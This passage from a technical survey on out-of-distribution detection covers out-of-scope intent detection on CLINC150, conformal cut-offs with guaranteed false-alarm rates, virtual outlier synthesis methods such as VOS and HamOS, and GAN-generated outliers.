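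Crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope queries, so the outliers resemble the ID data in style. Some out-of-scope queries were failed attempts to write a query for one of the intents. Workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Such data take a lot of work to collect, and only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope.

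Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. There are 100 out-of-scope queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and a larger version of the dataset has 250 for training. The threshold method flags a query when the classifier's probability falls below a cut-off. Larson and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best validation score, counting out-of-scope as an intent. This method therefore also used labelled outliers, though not to train the classifier.

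The separate binary classifier had 15,000 in-scope training queries and only 250 outliers. To reduce the imbalance, Larson and colleagues either cut the in-scope queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia to the outliers. The results below are for BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the queries. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system flagged.

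| Method | Out-of-scope training queries | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the classifier's probability | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Binary classifier, fewer in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary classifier, Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

With the standard training set, the threshold caught more outliers than the extra class did, and the same was true for six of the seven classifiers in the study. With 250 outliers, the extra class did better than either binary classifier. It also caught more outliers than the threshold had with the standard set, but the study doesn't include a threshold result for the larger set.

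The class proportions probably explain much of the extra class's low recall. The standard training set has one out-of-scope query for every 150 in-scope queries, while the test set has one for every 4.5. By the earlier reasoning, an ideal detector trained on the first mix would make the fewest errors on the second by flagging any query with an out-of-scope probability above about 3%, but the extra-class method flags a query only when out-of-scope is the most probable of the 151 classes. When Larson and colleagues halved the number of in-scope training queries and kept the same 100 out-of-scope queries, the extra class's recall rose for all seven classifiers.

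Balancing the training data did not solve the problem for the binary classifier. Cutting the in-scope set from about 15,000 queries to 1,000, with 250 outliers, made a fifth of the training data out of scope, close to the share in the test. But this removed most of the in-scope examples that show where the boundary lies. Adding Wikipedia sentences as outliers made the two sets equal in size, but few of those sentences look like requests to an assistant. Among texts that do, the classifier still had about 15,000 in-scope examples and 250 outliers to train on, so the boundary there would hardly move.

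The study doesn't show which method ranks queries best, because each result combines a score with one cut-off and there are no AUROC figures to separate the two. Larson and colleagues also leave out precision, the share of flagged queries that are really out of scope. They justify this by arguing that accepting an out-of-scope query is the worse error, since it produces a completely wrong answer, while a false alarm only prompts the user to try again. By that reasoning, the extra class should have had a lower cut-off than it did.

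Tuned thresholds also worked less well for some classifiers when the number of training queries varied between intents. Recall fell from 49.1% to 13.3% for a small neural network and from 31.2% to zero for Rasa, a platform for building assistants, but stayed at about 53% for BERT.

Researchers still use CLINC150, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), but some later studies avoid the comparison by training without its outliers. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses them only for evaluation, and *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 into the test set.

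### Cut-offs with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A developer can control false alarms without trusting the discriminator's probabilities. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do this by comparing a new input's score with the scores of $n$ ID samples held out of training. If low scores indicate outliers, the conformal p-value of $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

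Here $\#$ counts the held-out samples whose scores are no higher than that of $x$. If nine of 999 held-out samples score no higher than $x$, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 5% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, because the score of a new ID input is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000 scores and so has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50.

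This is nearly the same as the usual threshold, which lets 95% of held-out ID samples pass, but the added 1 makes the guarantee exact for any number of samples. The score can come from a softmax, an energy function or even a discriminator trained on poor proxies. With poor proxies, the system catches fewer outliers, but the false-alarm rate doesn't rise.

The guarantee requires the held-out samples and the new ID inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. The method assumes nothing about the outliers.

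The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual rate for a single set. With 100 held-out samples and a target of 10%, about 5.5% of sets lead to a false-alarm rate above 15%. Larger sets reduce this risk, but low targets need many samples. Even with 1,600 samples and a target of 1%, the actual rate can easily be 1.5%.

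Bates and colleagues raise the p-values enough that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out samples, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%. Raising the p-values makes the system flag fewer inputs, so it misses more outliers.

### Using labelled outliers

The simplest way to use labelled outliers is to train a discriminator on them and compute conformal p-values from its output. The guarantee holds as long as the held-out ID samples are not used in training. Because a binary classifier sometimes detects fewer outliers than a model of the ID data alone, Liang, Sesia and Sun developed a method that can combine the two approaches.

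The basic version of the method trains one model on ID samples and another on outliers. Each model assigns the new input a p-value, which is small when the input looks unlike that model's training data. The method then divides the ID p-value by the outlier p-value. Suppose two inputs both have an ID p-value of 4%. One resembles the known outliers and has an outlier p-value of 50%, so its ratio is 0.08. The other resembles neither group and has an outlier p-value of 2%, so its ratio is 2. The first input is the stronger candidate for an alarm because its ratio is lower.

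The ratio is not a valid p-value, so the method ranks it among the ratios of the held-out ID samples. This restores the guarantee, again assuming only that the ID samples are exchangeable. The method can also choose among several models automatically, using a rule that treats the new input and the held-out ID samples alike. Liang, Sesia and Sun warn against trying several models and keeping the one that flags the most inputs, because they found that this greatly increases false alarms.

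### Controlling the share of false alarms

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. In the earlier example, with 1% of inputs OOD and a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 14% of alarms were correct. Controlling the false discovery rate directly limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values in one batch depend on one another because they are computed from the same held-out samples. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate if the ID inputs are independent of one another and of the held-out samples.

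The procedure can require a lot of ID data. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of at most 0.1%, which are possible only with at least 999 held-out ID samples. Flagging just one input would require at least 99,999.

Marandon and colleagues combine this procedure with a trained classifier that needs no labelled outliers. They split the ID samples into two parts and mix the second part with the unlabelled test inputs. A classifier learns to separate the first part from the mixture. Only the mixture contains outliers, so the outliers tend to get the highest scores. The second part supplies the comparison scores for the p-values. Training treats these samples exactly like the ID inputs among the test data, because both are used only as part of the mixture.

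The false-discovery guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, if the ID samples and the ID test inputs are exchangeable given the outliers. Marandon and colleagues tested it on six datasets with 5,000 ID samples and 1,000 test inputs, of which 100 were outliers. The target was 10%. The table shows the average share of outliers found:

| Dataset | Isolation forest, ID data only | Random forest, trained on the mixture | Support vector machine, trained on the mixture |
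|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| MNIST digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

All three methods kept the false discovery rate within the target. On MNIST, the random forest did so while missing 97% of the outliers, which was possible because the guarantee does not limit misses. Marandon and colleagues caution that a model of the ID data alone may do better when outliers are very rare, since the mixture then contains too few of them to learn from.

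The conformal guarantee relies on exchangeability, which can fail in deployment. A run of blurred photographs, for example, can push the false alarm rate above the target, as it can with the usual threshold. Ordinary conformal methods also can't easily use clustering among outliers, such as network attacks during certain hours, because treating inputs from those hours differently breaks the symmetry that the guarantee requires.

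*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids the second problem by pairing each test input with a separate ID sample. Both members of a pair receive the same weight, which is higher at times or places where outliers seem common. The number of ID partners that look suspicious is then used to estimate the number of false alarms. The method requires only that swapping an ID test input with its partner leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it uses one extra ID sample per input. It does not solve the problem of blurred photographs, because a blurred test image and a sharp partner are not interchangeable.

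In each of these methods, the developer still chooses the target rate. A target of 5% has a clear meaning, unlike an output of 0.5, which depends on how many proxies were in the training set. But whether 5% is acceptable depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each kind of error is, and the discriminator learns neither from its training data. Training on outliers can therefore replace the confidence score with a better one, but the developer still has to choose the cut-off.

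## Virtual outliers sampled in feature space

Outlier Exposure needs a large collection of images or texts from outside the training distribution, which many tasks lack. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) needs no such collection. It samples feature vectors, of the kind the network's last layer takes as input, at the edge of the region that in-distribution (ID) images occupy, and uses them as outlier proxies. These outliers are "virtual" because they are not computed from images.

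Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. A street scene may contain familiar cars and an unfamiliar moose, so the system has to judge each box separately. In ordinary image classification, VOS treats the whole image as one box.

### How VOS draws an outlier

Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector that the network computes for an object $x$ just before its last layer. VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, adding the newest at each training step and dropping the oldest. From the queues it computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

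$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)^{\top}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of stored objects in class $k$, and $N$ is the total. The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread around their class mean in each direction.

VOS then treats the features of each class as a normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and covariance. It draws random vectors $v$ from this distribution and keeps those whose density is below a small value $\epsilon$:

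$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}\,|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\; e^{-d^2(v)/2} < \epsilon, \qquad d^2(v) = (v-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)$$

The number of features is $m$, and the Mahalanobis distance $d(v)$ measures how far $v$ is from the class mean in standard deviations. In practice, Du and colleagues draw 10,000 vectors for each class and keep only the least likely one, rather than choosing $\epsilon$ directly.

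### The loss on energy

The last layer turns each virtual outlier into logits, from which VOS computes the energy $E$. In object detectors, the energy also includes a learned weight for each class, because some classes have far more objects than others. A small network $\phi$ then converts the energy into a probability of being ID:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}$$

The loss is

$$L_{\text{uncertainty}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{virtual}}\big[-\log(1-D(v))\big]$$

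This is the cross-entropy of a binary discriminator $D$ whose only input is the energy, with both groups weighted equally. If $\phi$ increases with the energy, minimizing the loss lowers the energy of ID data and raises the energy of virtual outliers.

Du and colleagues introduce the loss as a smooth version of an error count with the boundary at zero energy. The count they print has its signs reversed, since it penalises virtual outliers for positive energy and ID objects for negative energy. The version that matches their description is

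$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathbb{1}\{E(v)\le 0\}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}\{E(x)>0\}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

VOS adds this loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the detector's usual loss only for the last third of training, because earlier features don't separate the classes well enough to estimate useful distributions. At test time, VOS uses $D(x)$ as the score, with the usual 95% threshold. Du and colleagues call the loss "hyperparameter-free" because it has no energy margins to tune, but a developer still has to choose its weight, when to introduce it, the length of the queues and how many samples to keep.

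### Where the samples lie

The object detector's features have 1,024 dimensions, so a Gaussian sample's squared distance $d^2$ from its class mean is the sum of 1,024 squared standard normal variables. This sum averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A typical sample therefore lies about 32 standard units from the mean, and nearly all samples lie between 30 and 34. The farthest of 10,000 samples is at about 34.7.

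The virtual outliers therefore form a thin shell, only about 8% farther out than the typical ID feature. Their density is about $10^{39}$ times lower than a typical sample's because small differences add up over many dimensions. The shell surrounds each class in all directions, so it doesn't have the one-sided gap that caused problems in the earlier one-dimensional example.

A detector that measured $d$ could separate this shell from Gaussian ID features almost perfectly. VOS can't, because the energy depends on the feature vector only through the logits. PASCAL VOC, one of the two ID datasets, has 20 classes and so 20 logits, each a weighted sum of the 1,024 features. A virtual outlier's extra distance is spread over random directions, so its logits vary only about 8% more around their class averages than those of ID objects. If the features were exactly Gaussian, no function of the 20 logits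 could separate the two groups with an AUROC above about 64%, whatever weights the last layer had.

Any larger benefit must therefore come from something else. Real features may differ from Gaussian samples in ways that the loss can use, or the ID half of the loss may improve the network by itself.

### Results on object detection

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 classes of everyday object, and on BDD-100k, which covers 10 classes of street object. The test outliers were images from COCO and OpenImages that they had checked by hand to make sure they contained none of the known classes. The table shows FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so each figure is the percentage of outlier objects the detector accepted. All the methods use the same type of network.

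| Method | VOC, COCO outliers | VOC, OpenImages outliers | BDD, COCO outliers | BDD, OpenImages outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 71.0 | 73.1 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| Energy score | 56.9 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Images from a GAN as outliers | 60.9 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 50.6 |
| CSI (self-supervised training) | 59.9 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 37.1 |
| VOS | 47.5 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 35.5 |

These were strong results for 2022, especially since mean average precision, the usual measure of how well a detector finds and classifies known objects, hardly changed (48.9 with VOS, 48.7 without). But on BDD, VOS led CSI by only 2.8 points with COCO outliers and 1.5 with OpenImages outliers, and the standard deviation of VOS's results between runs was about two points. Outlier Exposure with real images ranked the COCO outliers slightly better than VOS, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 88.7%.

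Replacing the Gaussian tail with other proxies made detection worse. With VOC as the ID data and COCO as the outliers, the energy score without any proxies had an AUROC of 83.7%. The AUROC fell to 68.0% when the proxies were ID features with added noise, and to 66.0% when they were randomly chosen background regions of the training images. These proxies were probably too close to the ID data. Plain Gaussian noise, unrelated to the ID features, reached 86.0%, so nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy score didn't require samples from the edge of the ID data.

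The form of the loss also mattered. Treating the virtual outliers as an extra class raised FPR95 on VOC from 47.5% to 65.3% and lowered mean average precision to 47.0. The squared penalty of Liu and colleagues gave an FPR95 of 49.8% on VOC, close to that of VOS, but 54.3% on BDD, compared with 44.3% for VOS.

Another experiment varied how many of the 10,000 samples VOS kept for each class, this time with noisy copies of VOC images as the outliers. Keeping ten instead of one raised FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.3%. Yet the tenth-farthest sample is barely closer than the farthest, at about 34.2 units compared with 34.7. FPR95 rose and fell without a steady trend at intermediate settings, so much of this variation may be due to chance differences between training runs.

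### Objections to the Gaussian model

If the features aren't Gaussian, the shell may be in the wrong place. VOS estimates the covariance from the stored features, so their average squared distance from their class means is 1,024 whatever their distribution. But individual distances can vary much more than in a Gaussian. Suppose half the ID features lie 26 units from their class mean and half lie 37 units away. The average squared distance is still about 1,024, so VOS places its outliers at about 34.7 units, closer to the mean than half the ID data.

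A virtual outlier could also fall inside another class, since VOS checks its density only under the class it came from. Li and Zhang (2025) raise this problem in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and illustrate it with a two-dimensional projection of CIFAR-10 features. If the classes were exactly Gaussian, a virtual outlier would almost never fall inside another class in 1,024 dimensions, because a random step away from one class mean is very unlikely to lead towards another. The objection therefore depends largely on the features not being Gaussian.

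The features also change as the network trains, so the queues contain vectors from slightly older versions of the network, and an outlier placed well at one step may be badly placed later. Starting to sample outliers late in training reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, argue that finding the right position for an outlier is intractable while the class centres keep moving.

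### Nearest neighbours

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) introduces NPOS, which drops the Gaussian model of the ID features. It measures how far each ID feature is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. A large distance means few ID features lie nearby, so NPOS treats the features with the largest distances as the boundary of the data. It adds Gaussian noise to these boundary features to create candidate outliers and keeps the candidates farthest from the ID data.

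This lets the boundary follow clusters of any shape. The paper reports that NPOS improved FPR95 by 13.40% over VOS. However, noise around a boundary feature can point inwards as well as outwards. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, notes that some of the samples can lie within the training data. Such samples have energies far from the target for outliers, so a squared loss would give them a large influence. OVOR instead uses the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

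### A generator against a discriminator

In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate discriminator on its features. To generate some easy outliers, they find the smallest and largest values of each feature in each batch of images and sample vectors uniformly between these limits. Most of these vectors lie far from the ID data, which occupy only narrow parts of the feature space.

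The harder outliers come from a generator that learns to imitate the ID features of each class. The method shifts a generated feature slightly in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score, which moves it towards the boundary of the ID data. As the generator and discriminator improve against each other, these outliers become harder to recognise. The discriminator also receives a class label with each feature, so the method can use real features with the wrong label as additional outliers.

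The final score multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's output, a combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived as $s_2$. On CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, it lowered FPR95 from 41.1% for softmax to 5.0%. Generalized ODIN, the best competing method in the main comparison, reached 9.3%, but that comparison didn't include VOS.

Pei and colleagues support their objection to the Gaussian model with plots from networks that have only two or three features, where the classes form narrow rays. They also tried replacing uniform sampling with Gaussian sampling in their own method. With two features, uniform sampling reached an AUROC of 96.5% and Gaussian sampling 94.3%. With 512 features both reached 98.1%, and with 1,024 they differed by only 0.3 points. So in networks of realistic size, the distribution of the easy outliers hardly mattered once the method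 also had a generator.

### Fixed positions for outliers

POP, a method by Gong and colleagues, represents outliers without sampling them. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, and training normally adjusts these vectors along with the features. POP adds a few vectors to represent outliers and fixes all the vectors before training.

The positions come from a tree of class labels, in which cat and dog are close and cat and truck are far apart. If $d_{ij}$ is the height of the lowest branch that contains both classes, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is

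$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{ij}+1}$$

The largest distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 3, which gives a cosine of 0.25. The best setting added two outlier vectors at a distance of 4 from every class and from each other, which gives a cosine of 0.2. Training uses only in-distribution images but includes the outlier vectors among the possible answers, so the network learns to keep in-distribution features away from them. The loss also penalises confusing a cat with a truck more than confusing it with a dog.

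On CIFAR-10, fixing the classifier without any outlier vectors gave an average FPR95 of 27.5%. Adding the vectors lowered it to 23.9%, and then adding the new loss lowered it to 21.3%. In the main results, what appears to be the same complete method has an FPR95 of 16.5%, and the gap between these two figures is larger than the effect of the outlier vectors. The label tree also had a clear effect, since randomly chosen fixed vectors gave 32.4%. POP trained about 7 times faster than NPOS, which spends much of its time computing distances to ID features.

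### Markov chains between classes

Li and Zhang propose HamOS to produce more varied outliers. They scale the features to length one, which places them on a sphere, and start a chain of samples at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes. A point counts as more outlying the greater its average distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes.

Each new outlier starts from the previous one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives that point a random momentum and simulates its path over the sphere, with a force that pulls it towards more outlying regions. It then accepts or rejects the path's endpoint by a probabilistic rule. HamOS also rejects the endpoint if its estimated ID density is much higher than at the starting midpoint. This second check, which VOS lacks, keeps outliers from drifting into a class. The chain can travel much farther than added noise would move a boundary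 feature, so its outliers range from difficult to easy.

The virtual outliers are meant to have a low probability of belonging to any known class. The printed loss is the average of the logarithms of the class probabilities, which add up to one, so minimising it would make the network confident in one class. The loss is probably missing a minus sign, since adding one would give the Outlier Exposure loss, which spreads the probability evenly across the classes.

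### Directions in which the data hardly vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, choose the direction of an outlier as well as its distance. For each class, they find the directions in which the features vary most, up to at least 90% of the total variance. The remaining directions are those in which ID features hardly vary, so even a small step along one of them leads away from the data. A virtual outlier has the form

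$$z = \hat\mu_k + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a low-variance direction or an average of several. The method sets $\alpha$ so that the Mahalanobis distance of the outlier falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances of held-out ID features. The range therefore comes from the actual features and doesn't require them to be Gaussian.

An outlier displaced along a single direction differs from a typical VOS outlier, even at a similar distance from the mean. In a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, the 95th percentile of that distance is about 33 standard deviations. A typical VOS outlier deviates by about one standard deviation along each of the 1,024 directions, whereas an outlier displaced along one direction deviates by all 33 in that direction.

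Karzanov and Detyniecki tested on near outliers, such as dog breeds missing from the training set, defective versions of known industrial objects (MVTec) and retinal images with other eye diseases. In Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour during training and a different one in the outlier set. All the models in the table use the energy score:

| ID dataset | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, VOS | AUROC, geometric method |
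|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| MVTec | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Retinal images | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |

The geometric method's gain over VOS is large on MVTec, where VOS did much worse than training without outliers. Compared with training without outliers, the geometric method improved results only a little, lowering FPR95 from 27.69% to 23.08%. Both figures are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a difference of three images out of 65. The paper's main results include no measure of spread between runs.

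### How much the outliers contribute

Li and Zhang compared their own method with VOS and NPOS, as did Gong and colleagues. The table gives average FPR95, with in-distribution inputs as the positive class. The two groups used different training procedures and test sets, so only results from the same group are comparable.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and Zhang** | | | 1,000 classes |
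| Softmax | 32.2% | 59.8% | – |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| **Gong and colleagues** | | | 200 classes |
| Softmax | 38.8% | 57.6% | 42.7% |
| VOS | 45.2% | 59.8% | 47.9% |
| NPOS | 24.2% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| POP | 16.5% | 47.8% | 37.3% |

VOS did worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10 in both comparisons. Du and colleagues had reported 24.9% for VOS on this dataset and 51.1% for softmax. In Li and Zhang's experiments, the VOS result had a standard deviation of 21 points, so it depends heavily on the training run.

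NPOS had a much lower FPR95 than VOS on CIFAR-10, but better outliers may explain only part of the difference. CIDER, which trains the features of each class to cluster tightly on a sphere and uses no outliers, came within two points of NPOS on CIFAR-10 and did better than NPOS on the other two datasets.

Comparing HamOS with CIDER is a better way to judge the value of virtual outliers, because HamOS uses the CIDER loss by default. Adding the outliers and an ordinary classification loss lowered FPR95 by 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Some of the paper's percentages look larger because they are relative. For example, its reported 27.17% improvement over NPOS on CIFAR-10 amounts to 3.9 percentage points.

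A method's average can also hide poor results on individual datasets. In Gong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, VOS missed 59.2% of house-number images, while softmax missed 24.2%. POP had the best average on CIFAR-100 but missed 66.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59.1% for softmax.

### What the features do not register

Any detector that uses only the network's features $h(x)$ has the form $D(x) = g(h(x))$ for some function $g$. If an ID image $a$ and an outlier $b$ have the same features, then $D(a) = D(b)$, whatever virtual outliers the developer used to train $g$. Better sampling can change how the detector divides the feature space, but it can't help the detector tell $a$ from $b$.

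This could happen with Colored MNIST, where each digit has a fixed colour in training, so a network could identify every digit by colour alone. If all sevens were red in training, such a network would give a red three the same features as a red seven. The networks in Karzanov and Detyniecki's experiment evidently encoded more than colour, since they detected most of the recoloured digits, but ordinary classification training doesn't guarantee this. Karzanov and Detyniecki warn that virtual outliers may overlap with normal samples, or fall into irrelevant regions, if the features don't separate normal from abnormal inputs.

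Real outlier proxies can help in such a case because they pass through the whole network. If a red three were used as a proxy, the network could lower its loss on that image only by responding to shape, and training would adjust the early layers to do so. A virtual outlier enters just before the last layer. The ID part of the VOS loss still changes the early layers, but it is computed without any red threes.

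Sampling at an earlier layer might preserve differences that later layers discard. Du and colleagues moved VOS's sampling back one layer, and FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 50.2% on VOC and from 44.3% to 49.7% on BDD. They attribute the rise to the earlier features being less useful for telling the classes apart. Training all the layers on a new kind of difference requires actual inputs as proxies, and a developer without a suitable collection would have to generate them.

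## Outlier images and texts made by generative models

Developers can train the whole network on generated images and texts, as they can on real outliers, without needing an existing collection. But they have to steer the generator towards samples that differ from the in-distribution (ID) data without being too easy to reject. The ID samples are also usually real while the outliers are generated, and the detector should not learn that difference.

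### A generator trained alongside the classifier

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, by Kimin Lee and colleagues, introduced the loss that Outlier Exposure (OE) later applied to real photographs. Its own proxies came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers into images and a discriminator $D$ learns to tell them from real ones. The method trains both together with the classifier $p(y \mid x)$:

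$$\min_G \max_D \min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far the classifier's output on generated images is from the uniform distribution $u$ and differs from the OE term only by a constant. The last two terms are the usual GAN objective, which rewards the generator for producing images that look like ID data.

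The second term rewards the generator for images that leave the classifier unsure, and the GAN terms reward it for images that resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues expect images that balance the two to lie at the edge of the ID data. They wanted proxies there because of a two-dimensional experiment. With 100 proxies spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident just outside the ID classes, but with 100 proxies in a square 40 units wide it did not.

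The objective does not guarantee that compromise. A perfect discriminator gives $D(x) = 0$ for every generated image outside the ID data, at any distance, so the GAN terms don't favour nearer images. They pull images towards the edge only if the discriminator is imperfect and its output changes gradually. Training also doesn't push the generator towards images on which the classifier is wrongly confident, because the generator and the classifier are both trained to lower the second term. The discriminator's step raises the objective, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' argument that training must converge because each step lowers it.

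A CIFAR-10 classifier that accepted 95% of in-distribution (ID) images caught 14.0% of LSUN scenes without the method and 39.1% with it. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. However, these tests used a separate network trained and tuned for each set of test outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the test with the published code, its default settings and a single network for all test sets. The results below are averages, with OOD as the positive class for FPR95. The last row shows the GAN-trained network after fine-tuning with OE on real images.

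| Training | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| With the GAN | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| With the GAN, then real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

Training on GAN images slightly improved the overall ranking but increased false alarms on CIFAR-10, while training on real photographs helped a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues left out larger images and text because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably.

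### Keeping the discriminator as the detector

The 2017 method discards the GAN's discriminator after training. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, keep it and use $D(x)$ as the score. Their discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real proxies}}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

while the generator tries to lower the last term. Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ gives OpenGAN-0, which trains on generated outliers alone.

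Earlier researchers had found GAN discriminators to be poor detectors, and the density ratio may explain why. If the generator succeeds completely, its samples follow the ID distribution. The ratio is then 1, and the best discriminator outputs 50% for every input in that distribution. The loss doesn't determine its output for other inputs. The discriminator can be a useful detector only earlier in training, while the generator's samples still differ from the ID data.

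Kong and Ramanan save the discriminator at many points during training and choose the version that best separates ID samples from a validation set of real outliers, because neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked. OpenGAN-0 therefore needs real outliers too, though not for training.

They also found it better to generate feature vectors than images. The best version works on the features of a finished classifier, just before its last layer, so its outliers are virtual ones. In one test, the ID data were the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits or street scenes. The researchers used one of these datasets for training or selection and tested on all four. The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve combinations in which the test outliers came from a different dataset:

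| Outliers used | Detector on pixels | Detector on features |
|---|---|---|
| Real outliers only | 51.2% | 89.3% |
| Generated outliers, version chosen with real ones | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Real and generated outliers | 95.9% | 98.0% |

A discriminator trained on the pixels of one outlier dataset did no better than chance on the other outlier datasets, and generated outliers almost completely fixed this. When the training set also included real outliers, the last saved version of the discriminator worked, so there was no need to select among saved versions. This is presumably because the discriminator always had outliers to separate from the in-distribution data.

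The house numbers, digits and street scenes differ greatly from Tiny ImageNet, but CIFAR-10, like Tiny ImageNet, consists of photographs of objects. OpenGAN-0 did much worse on Cityscapes, where it had to find pixels of unlisted objects, such as strollers, in street photographs. Its AUROC was 70.9%, slightly below the softmax score's 72.1%. A discriminator trained on real outlier pixels reached 86.1%, and adding generated features raised this to 88.5%.

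In another test, which split each dataset's classes into known and unknown, OpenGAN-0 had the best AUROC on all four datasets. But Kong and Ramanan appear to have chosen the discriminator using the same validation sets they report results on, so those figures are probably too high.

### Decoding outliers with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, made it practical to generate realistic outliers. Stable Diffusion generates images from a text prompt, but a developer can't easily describe in words the images at the edge of the training data. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents Dream-OOD, a method that doesn't need such a description.

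A text encoder turns each class name $y$ into a vector $T(y)$, which the diffusion model uses as its instruction. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder whose output $z$, scaled to length one, points towards the vector of the correct class:

$$-\log \frac{e^{T(y)^{\top}z/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{T(j)^{\top}z/t}}$$

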